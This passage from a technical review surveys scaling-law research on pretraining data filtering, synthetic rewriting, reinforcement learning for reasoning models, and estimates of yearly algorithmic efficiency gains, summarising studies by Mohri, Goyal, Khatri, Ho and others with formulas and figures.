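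The other reason is that a larger model loses less from poor text. A small model has few parameters, so learning about spam or garbled pages leaves it less capacity to learn something more useful. A large model can learn to predict both good and bad text, and may learn something useful from the bad pages, such as which names tend to occur together.

### Fitting the filter to the budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied the first effect in CLIP models, which learn to match images to captions. A popular filter kept the 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs that an existing model rated as the best matches. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model with filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate on average over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model with unfiltered data was better. By then,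 the first model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, and the second fewer than four times. Both models were the same size, so the reversal came from repetition rather than greater capacity.

Their rule for choosing a filter starts with the usual power law. After n examples, the error is

y = a·n^b + d

where d is the irreducible error and b is negative. A more negative b means that the error falls faster, so b measures how useful the data is. They assume that this usefulness decays with a half-life of τ repetitions:

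b_(k+1) = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b_(k+1) is the value of b on the model's (k+1)th pass over the data. To apply the rule, one sorts the pool by quality, cuts it into equal buckets, and trains a separate model on each bucket for several passes to estimate that bucket's b and τ. The best tenth of the data had b = -0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had b = -0.10. After about four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth on its first pass, so the best tenth's half-life was roughly four passes.

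For a mixture of p buckets, the half-life of each is p times longer, because each image is compared with the captions of other examples and a larger pool offers more new comparisons. The mixture's b is the average over its buckets after this adjustment:

b_mix = (1/p)·Σ b_i·(1/2)^(k/(p·τ_i))

Putting these values into the error formula gives a predicted error for the top 10%, 20% or 30% of the data at any budget, and the developer picks the subset with the lowest. The predicted best subset was the top 10% for budgets up to 100 million examples, the top 20% from 100 million to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. In the actual runs, the top 10% was best at 32 million examples and the top 30% at 640 million.

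The method is useful because it compares mixtures without training on them. However, the buckets came from a single pool, and Goyal and colleagues say it is unclear whether b and τ would be the same in a pool 100 times larger. The adjustment for mixtures may also not apply to language models, because their training doesn't involve comparing examples with one another.

### Language models without a filter

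Mohri and colleagues asked whether filtering pretraining data is worthwhile at all, given enough compute. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DCLM pool and filtered each one, keeping the same proportion of tokens as at full size. They then trained Transformers with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, varying the length of training and tuning the weight decay to limit the damage from repetition. For each data set, they looked for the lowest loss across all model sizes and training lengths. The test text was a mixture of ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks.

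In the 670-million-token pool, the smallest model did worse with unfiltered text than with any of the first four filters in the table, even after 100 billion tokens of training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filters, and a billion-parameter model trained on it reached the lowest loss overall, 3.37. As compute increased, unfiltered text went from the worst data set to the best, and larger models reached the crossover sooner.

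DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of this pool, very little for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb kept. The unfiltered pool still did better with a large enough model and enough training, so the small size of the filtered set was not the only cause of the crossover.

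They tested the tolerance for bad text more directly by adding junk to the pool, either random sequences of 10,000 made-up words or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters, the gap for the made-up words was closing, and a 20% dose slightly improved the loss. Adding shuffled pages lowered the loss after about 11 billion tokens of training, except in the version with eight times as much shuffled text as real text. That version had not yet caught up after 100 billion tokens.

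Shuffled pages still contain information, since a page about France mentions Paris in any word order. Their one drawback was that the model's predictions for the first token of a document got worse, because there is no earlier text to indicate whether the document is shuffled. This matters little for most uses.

Mohri and colleagues explain these results with a simple model that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of limited rank to predict outputs. The rank stands in for the size of a neural network. The data mixes several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. If the rank is at least the number of tasks, the model can learn all of them without interference, so adding a junk task does no harm. If the rank is lower, the model can capture only the most important directions, and a junk task may displace a useful one. Because the model is linear and its tasks are perfectly separable, it shows how the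 effect could arise but doesn't predict where the crossover falls.

### Text that still needs removing

Large models can learn to treat poor writing separately, but false statements in ordinary prose are harder to separate because nothing marks them as false. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that false claim.

They work out when a filter helps in such cases. Suppose that a fraction p of the relevant training text supports the right answer. Let r be the share of the wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the share of the right text that it keeps. In their model, filtering lowers the loss on that answer by

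-ln(p + (1 - p)·r)

The gain is positive only if r is less than 1, so the filter must remove proportionally more wrong text than right text. A very strict filter can fail this condition by removing nearly every page with the right answer. A perfect filter, with r = 0, gains at most -ln(p), which is small if most of the text is already correct.

To estimate p, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. This makes p about 0.94, so a perfect filter would lower the loss by about 0.07. The other three subjects had similar or better ratios. But the search relied on rare keywords, so it provides little evidence about subjects where falsehoods are common, such as popular medical claims.

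### The forecast of 10^30 FLOP

These pools are tiny compared with the whole archive, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb at several pool sizes. For a model with M parameters and an unfiltered pool of m tokens, they define N*(M, m) as the smallest number of tokens for which the model must train on the unfiltered pool to beat the lowest loss it could reach with any amount of training on the filtered pool.

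For a fixed model size, the number of passes needed to reach N* grows with the pool. With a billion parameters, N* came after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model reached the crossover with the smallest pool but never with the largest. Increasing the model size reduced the number of passes.

To extend this to 240 trillion tokens, they needed to fix one more quantity, and they did this in two ways:

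- They fixed the training length at 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for DeepSeek V4. For each model size, this gives N* = 600M and a compute of 6MN* = 3,600M². The fitted curves then give the pool size at which the crossover occurs.
- They fixed the training length at four passes, so N* = 4m, and found the pool size at which each model size reaches the crossover.

In both cases, plotting compute against pool size on logarithmic axes gave almost a straight line. Extending either line to the full pool puts the crossover near 10^30 FLOP.

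The two estimates imply very different model sizes. At 10^30 FLOP, training on 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool, while training for four passes means about 170 trillion parameters. Even the smaller model would be 17 times the size of Moonshot's trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The agreement on compute is reassuring, but both estimates depend on the same measured crossovers. Some of those crossovers are extrapolated from runs that stopped too early, and the largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the real one. The 10^30 figure could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

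Filtering would be pointless today only if the error were much larger. Based on a 2025 estimate, Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 2,000 below the crossover. They also cite a forecast of 10^29 FLOP runs by 2030, which would still be a factor of ten below it. This crossover is for a comparison with RefinedWeb only.

Several differences between the experiments and real training could move the crossover. Mohri and colleagues used only dense Transformers and ordinary pretraining. Their pool dates from before 2023, so it contains little text written by AI. Developers also buy or collect text from outside Common Crawl, which makes repetition less of a problem and would probably delay the crossover.

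### How strict a filter should be now

Even if filtering is still worthwhile, the best filter may become looser as compute grows. Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3% of documents was best at 10^20 FLOP and keeping the top 30% was best at 10^23. Their main pool had 24 trillion tokens, so even the top 3% contained about 720 billion, far more than a 10^20 FLOP run needs. The shift also appeared in runs that never repeated text, where repetition can't explain it but the larger models' greater capacity could.

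The evidence for this trend is mixed. The runs used to fit the scaling laws went up to only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the 30% is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in a similar experiment with a quality classifier after allowing for noise, and suggests that the extrapolation explains the disagreement. If the trend continued, keeping the entire pool would be best by about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is consistent with the forecast of 10^30 because the pool had already been filtered with the RefinedWeb rules.

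Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that ten passes through a strictly filtered set gave better results than one pass through a set ten times larger that contained it. With a suitable training recipe, this held across several orders of magnitude of compute. They also found that some documents are worth repeating more often than others, so varying the number of repetitions can work better than repeating everything equally.

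### Rewriting text instead of repeating it

Developers can also get more out of a small set of good text by having a language model rewrite it, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured how much of the training text should be rewritten at each scale, counting the compute spent on rewriting. Their scaling law is

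L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are those of the Chinchilla formula. R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the amount of original text available. F is a penalty for repetition, which is zero until the original text has to be repeated. E(R) is the irreducible loss, which changes with R because rewritten text differs from the test text. A mixture with rewrites may therefore reach a loss that no amount of compute could reach with natural text, in which case its compute-equivalent gain is infinite.

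The total compute is 6ND + 4N_r·R·D, where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. The rewriter uses about 2N_r FLOP per token to read the original and the same again to write the new version. In the first set of experiments, it had 1.7 billion parameters, so each rewritten token took 6.8 × 10^9 FLOP. This is nearly three times the compute needed to train a target model with 400 million parameters on the token, and 5% of the compute needed for one with 22 billion.

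Rewriting a token therefore takes less compute relative to training on it as the target model grows, and the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. The team fitted the law to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP and then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 33 times as much compute. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction and was the lowest among four models with different shares of rewrites, at 0.983 bits per byte of test text, compared with 1.061 without any rewrites.

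Much of that improvement came from kinds of text that the original data lacked. On computer code, the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694, but on ordinary English web pages it didn't improve (0.827 without rewrites, 0.828 with them). The rewriter had trained on a lot of code and mathematics, and had used about ten times the compute of the 22-billion-parameter run. The accounting leaves out the rewriter's compute. So some of the gain is knowledge transferred from the rewriter.

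The second set of experiments mostly removed this advantage. The team limited the original text to 5 billion tokens and trained each rewriter on that text, with the same number of parameters as the target model. Only 7 million tokens of examples came from a stronger model. With 3 billion parameters, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes through the text to 71% with enough for 24. Without rewrites, the loss rose after three passes. Rewrites lowered the loss on mathematics and code at every compute budget, but helped on general knowledge questions only beyond six passes.

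Other studies disagree about whether the benefit of rewriting grows with model size.

| Source | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | Up to 22 billion parameters | Best share of rewrites grows with compute |
| Qin and colleagues, as Roberts and colleagues report | 14 to 600 million parameters | Paraphrases should stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters |
| *BeyondWeb* (2025) | 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | Lead over an earlier synthetic data set of 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points |
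| *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) | 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, further training in Portuguese | Rewriting adds 3.4 points with good source text and 0.5 with poor text at 7 billion; the pattern depends on scale |

The 22-billion-parameter run is the best evidence here because it tested Qin and colleagues' prediction at a larger size and contradicted it. The Portuguese result suggests that rewriting adds to the value of filtering and doesn't replace it, although both models used the same rewriter.

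The rewriter's size seems to matter much less. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for larger rewriters. It also reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced better results than a method that used a 70-billion-parameter model, at up to 30 times lower cost. If this holds, developers can keep the rewriter small as their models grow, and the cost of rewriting becomes negligible. Mohri and colleagues expect that synthetic data could push the crossover with unfiltered text to higher compute, because it adds to the supply of good text.

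### Shrinking the pool as well as the model

Comparing small models trained on text from the full filtered and unfiltered pools can mislead a laboratory about whether filtering will help in a very large run. Training a billion-parameter model on 670 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. DCLM-Baseline contains over 5,000 times as much text as this run needs, so the model never sees a document twice. Strict filtering therefore looks like a clear improvement, with no sign of a crossover beyond which weaker filtering works better.

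Mohri and colleagues used about the same compute to train a billion-parameter model, but also cut the whole pool to 670 million tokens. The filtered sets shrank in proportion, so the model soon ran out of good text, as a giant model would with the full archive. After about one pass, training on unfiltered text gave better results than training on RefinedWeb. This reversal occurred at 4 × 10^18 FLOP, whereas they expect it in full-size training only at around 10^30 FLOP.

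A single small-scale experiment shows that a crossover exists but not where it falls at full size. The number of passes that the billion-parameter model needed rose tenfold as the pool grew from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, so assuming that one pass is always enough would have put the crossover far too early. Finding this trend took experiments across a grid of pool sizes, model sizes and training lengths, which used over 20,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. That is a lot of compute for a university but very little compared with a frontier training run.

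## Reinforcement learning on reasoning

The evidence so far concerns pretraining, but researchers attribute much of the progress since late 2024 to reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models on problems with checkable answers. The gain from this stage probably grows with scale, because it depends on the quality of the pretrained model. However, nobody has measured this growth the way Gundlach and colleagues measured growth in the Transformer's gain.

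### How the training works

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on worked solutions so it learns to write out its reasoning before answering. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at a problem, such as a competition question with a known answer or a programming task with tests. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

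GRPO, a widely used version of the method, gives each attempt the weight

(r_i - mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the attempt's reward (1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong), and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about -0.6. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

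OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model of this kind, in late 2024, and developers have expanded this stage of training quickly since. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training for GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Pretraining scaling laws can't account for this kind of progress. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho concedes that none of the estimates of software progress he collected, including his own, fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about its compute.

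### An estimate of the gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate the pretraining compute needed to match a reasoning model's score. They divided this by the training compute of the non-reasoning model they believed the reasoning model came from. For o1 and GPT-4o, the gain was about 9x on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and a similar pair of Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

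Some of this gain comes from the model thinking longer when people use it. For the Claude pair, Ho and Berg found that training and extended thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be about a threefold gain from each. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which the gain in training compute doesn't include.

The amount of compute used for reasoning training is also uncertain. Ho and Berg assume that it added less than 20% to the compute of the models they studied. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. Both can be right only if GPT-4o, which Ho and Berg treat as o3's base, took more than five times as much compute to train as GPT-4.

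Ho and Berg suggest that the gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's on these benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the Transformer gains of 77 and 352 above, although those are gains in loss, not benchmark scores. Their estimate can't show whether the gain depends on scale, because it covers only two base models, from different developers.

### Why the base model should matter

Forethought gives two reasons to expect scale dependence. A model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce success, and several studies report that small models level off far below larger, longer-trained ones.

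The first reason follows from the GRPO formula. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is 1.6%, so the model would learn nothing from nearly all the compute used for attempts. A better base model can therefore learn from problems that a weaker one can't. Developers can partly avoid this by starting with easier problems, so the threshold depends on the choice of problems as well as on model size.

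Forethought calls it "deeply uncertain" whether the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning depends on scale. It finds no conclusive evidence, but would be surprised if the gain did not depend on scale at all. Some of its conclusions about automated research rely on this belief.

The argument is about the scale of the base model, but the gain from a better reinforcement learning method could also depend on the compute spent on reinforcement learning itself. There is more evidence about the second relationship.

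### Whether short runs predict long ones

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study this. Most of their experiments trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with about 17 billion active parameters. Every 100 updates, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems and recorded the share it solved, the pass rate. They then fitted

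R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

This formula has a ceiling, unlike a pretraining scaling law. A power law that the team fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The formula predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%.

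Settings that did better in short runs sometimes did worse in long ones. Small batches did better early, but larger batches overtook them. A limit of about 14,000 tokens per attempt also did better than a limit of 32,000 at first, then fell behind. The baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than 10% of attempts were reaching the length limit.

The fitted curves were more reliable than the early pass rates. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 chip-hours of stable runs closely predicted the next 8,000, and the same approach worked from 50,000 to 100,000 chip-hours for the dense model and from 16,000 to 45,000 for Scout. These extrapolations cover a factor of only two or three, far less than the pretraining extrapolation by Porian and colleagues. The runs were still substantial, since 8,000 chip-hours takes about four days on the 80 chips used for a typical run. The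 team excluded roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours from its fits because early training followed a different pattern.

The value of individual changes was harder to predict. In the early tests, computing the final layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. This change reduces small mismatches between the chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model. When the team removed it from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but Scout did worse. As with QK-normalization, testing only the smaller model would have missed the benefit.

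### Two ways a gain can grow during a run

The formula also shows how the gain of one reinforcement learning method over another changes as runs get longer. If the methods have different ceilings, the gain of the one with the higher ceiling grows without limit as the pass rate approaches the lower ceiling.

If the ceilings and starting points are equal, solving the formula for C gives

gain = (C_mid,old/C_mid,new) · u^(1/B_old - 1/B_new), with u = (R - R_0)/(A - R)

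The quantity u is 1 when the model has made half of its possible improvement and 19 when it has made 95%. Khatri and colleagues fitted B = 2.01 for ScaleRL with its usual loss function, CISPO, and B = 1.77 with an older one, DAPO. With these values, CISPO's gain over DAPO would grow by a factor of only about 1.2 between u = 1 and u = 19.

Ceilings therefore matter most. CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO in the early tests, but their ceilings were similar in the finished recipe. Both the other components and the run length had changed, so it is unclear which closed the gap.

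### Varying the base model

Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. This fits the idea that better base models gain more from reinforcement learning, but two models that differ in both design and pretraining can't establish a trend.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used more than 50,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard, and measured the share of test problems that each model got wrong. This error rate fell as a power of reinforcement learning compute, with an exponent that depended on the number of parameters N:

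k(N) = K_max/(1 + N_0/N)

Larger models had larger exponents, but the increase slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model because each update of a smaller model takes less compute. The same formula fitted Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest Llama solved about 50% of the test problems and the largest Qwen about 59%, so results depend on more than the size of the base model.

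One reason to be careful with the formula is that Tan and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every model, which may have suited some sizes better than others. Their power law also wrongly implies that every model eventually solves every problem, as a power law did for the 100,000-hour run. The runs probably ended before the models levelled off, so they show that larger models learn faster, but not that smaller ones would level off at lower performance.

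Comparing models at equal reinforcement learning compute also ignores the much larger amount of compute needed to pretrain a 72-billion-parameter model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, counted both stages. They used chess, where small models can learn a lot and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. For models of four sizes, they tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that

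R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀C_RL - log₁₀C_ref)

Here R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute. The function f gives R at a fixed reference compute, C_ref, and rises as the loss falls. The function g gives the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C_RL. It grew with the amount of pretraining text and, more weakly, with model size. Models pretrained for longer therefore solved more puzzles at C_ref and improved faster with more reinforcement learning.

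For the 20-million-parameter model, the only one whose runs were enough to estimate the ceiling, a lower pretraining loss also meant a higher ceiling. This directly supports the claim that weaker base models level off lower, although the base models compared differed in how long they had trained, not in size.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When Shen and colleagues used their formula to choose the model size as well, the best share rose from about 20% with 50 million parameters to 28% with 680 million. This suggests that the gain over pretraining alone grows with scale, but the largest of these budgets are around 10^20 FLOP, and the formula must eventually fail because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

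Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining often improved that second share more than reinforcement learning did. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose some correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones. If reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they can already sometimes solve, pretraining limits how much it can help.

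Shen and colleagues checked their findings on 14 versions of a billion-parameter language model, each pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, the longer-trained versions reached higher scores and improved faster. This experiment varied only the length of pretraining, so the evidence on model size comes from chess.

### Why there is no single curve

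Measuring a compute-equivalent gain requires one measure of compute and one of performance, and researchers don't agree on either for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues count chip-hours, so their results include savings from keeping chips busy, while Shen and colleagues count FLOP, which leaves those savings out.

Total FLOP alone doesn't describe a reinforcement learning run well. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the total into compute for generating attempts, grading them and updating the model. They compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at matched total compute, so larger models got fewer attempts and updates. For the 3-billion-parameter model with rule-based grading, training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a second language model graded the reasoning, that share fell to about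 44%, partly because grading now used compute. The best scores on separate tests of 500 questions ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4%, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences are too small to tell which grading method is better.

Whether a trend appears can depend on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents, not language models, and found that the average score in a game was hard to extrapolate. They compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels and used the wins to give each agent an Elo rating, as in chess. The ratings rose steadily with compute, and a line fitted to smaller runs predicted the rating of a run with up to 100 times more compute. But in one of the two games, the best model size did not always grow with the compute budget,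 and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

According to Forethought, reinforcement learning is probably most valuable for improving performance on tasks unlike those in training, and nobody has proposed a clear way to measure this. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on all the earlier stages, so an experiment would have to control the choice of data, pretraining and any training in between.

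The available results suggest the gain varies widely between tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined. Tan and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, and these improved on other mathematics tests but hardly at all on programming or science questions. The larger models got worse on logic puzzles, so the same training could have a large gain on one benchmark and a gain below 1 on another.

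## How fast efficiency improved at a fixed amount of compute

Researchers often estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. They get this rate from historical models, whose training compute was also growing, so it may not apply to a developer whose compute stays fixed. For small runs of a fixed size, the evidence suggests that efficiency improved by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.9 a year, and the higher figure comes almost entirely from the Transformer.

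### The threefold yearly rate

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. For 231 of them they had the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data:

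N_eff = N·e^(α'(Y - Y_0)) and D_eff = D·e^(β'(Y - Y_0))

Here Y is the publication date, Y_0 is a reference year, and α' and β' are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Fitting the loss formula with N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D gives both rates. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at a yearly rate of α' + β' and doubles every ln 2/(α' + β') years.

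The estimated doubling time for efficiency was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across the ten best of about 90 versions of the model, the median estimate was 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues got the 22,000-fold saving by extending this trend from 2014 to 2023. They call the extrapolation naive and note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the same figure but count from 2012. At one doubling every 8.4 months, eleven years would give a saving of about 54,000-fold, so yearly rates are safer to compare than totals.

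From the same fit, Ho and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to the Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is a surprisingly small share of all progress, about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 60 quoted earlier comes from an older translation test that they cite. In their model, the Transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every size of run. If its advantage grew with compute, some of that growth was probably counted in the yearly trend, because later models were also larger.

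### Later estimates

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI collects later estimates. Some researchers fit a statistical model, as described above. Others choose a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which rates models on a common capability scale, uses both methods. The essay also covers estimates by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker.

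| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| The same, comparing models directly | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| The same, simple regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because developers publish little about training compute and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long. With so few models, direct comparisons can be very misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over 12 months, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year.

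Ho's best guess is that efficiency improved 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Unlike most of the estimates in the table, his is meant to include all training after pretraining. He also makes a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which used about the same amount of training compute. gpt-oss-20b did much better on the exam questions of MMLU, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. This is one of the few comparisons at roughly constant compute, though it uses a single benchmark.

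None of these estimates can show whether efficiency gains grow with compute or stay constant. *Rosetta Stone* reports that it couldn't analyse scale dependence because its starting models didn't span enough orders of magnitude of compute.

Forecasts depend heavily on which estimate they use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware or more human researchers. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

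### Better algorithms and larger budgets

Another problem with fitting a trend to historical models is that the method assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. In practice, algorithms differ in quality, and developers choose how much compute to use after learning from small experiments how good theirs are.

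The argument is easiest to follow if the loss depends only on the amount of data. Then

ln L = ln B - β·ln D - β_year·(Y - Y_0) - β·ε

where ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the average for that date. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the yearly improvement divided by the improvement from more data. Nobody can observe ε, so the fit leaves it out.

If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. The bias reverses if a developer that is already ahead sees no need to scale up, because it then reaches a good loss with a modest amount of data.

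Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues. With a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between ε and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much algorithms vary between developers, which the simulation had to assume.

The evidence on direction comes from β. Controlled experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04 and attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. If selection caused the difference, they would be overstating progress by a factor of about nine, and effective compute would double roughly every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass estimate, and Ho, in an essay, calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

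However, Whitfill's formula for the bias suggests that selection can't explain the whole difference. If it did, the estimated rate of roughly 0.9 would equal about 9 times the true rate plus about 8 times the yearly growth in training data, with all rates on a logarithmic scale. The true rate would then be negative if training data had grown by more than about 12% a year, and it grew much faster than that. A ninefold correction is therefore probably too large, although the formula leaves out model size and a smaller bias in either direction remains possible.

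### Adding up the measured changes

Experiments avoid selection bias because the researchers choose the compute. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the gains from individual changes in their experiments to get a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. The switch from the LSTM to a Kaplan-rule Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and all the scale-invariant changes together 2.6. This total equals a gain of 2.1 times a year since 2012, compared with 2.83 times a year for a doubling every eight months. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the total.

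Their total gain for small runs is only about 76-fold. They multiplied the 7.9-fold gain they measured for the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3 by estimates from the literature of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens.

These two totals don't cover the same changes, because the 3,360 leaves out data and tokenizers. Without them, the small-scale total is about 16, so the contrast between small and large runs is even greater than in the published figures. Including them in the larger total gives about 16,000, which is close to 22,000. This agreement is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the plausible range for the extrapolated total was already wide enough to include 22,000, and the gain from filtered data probably shrinks as runs grow.

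### Holding compute fixed

Forethought uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. From 2017 to 2025, the efficiency gain over an LSTM reached 21,400-fold at the compute of a typical notable model, which had risen to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain reached only 155-fold. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second.

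The Transformer still accounts for most of that factor of 155. The Chinchilla rule makes almost no difference at 10^18 FLOP. Without these two, only the factor of 2.6 remains, which over eight years is one doubling about every six years. Tadepalli includes this factor among the estimates of efficiency progress but spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which gives about 9% a year.

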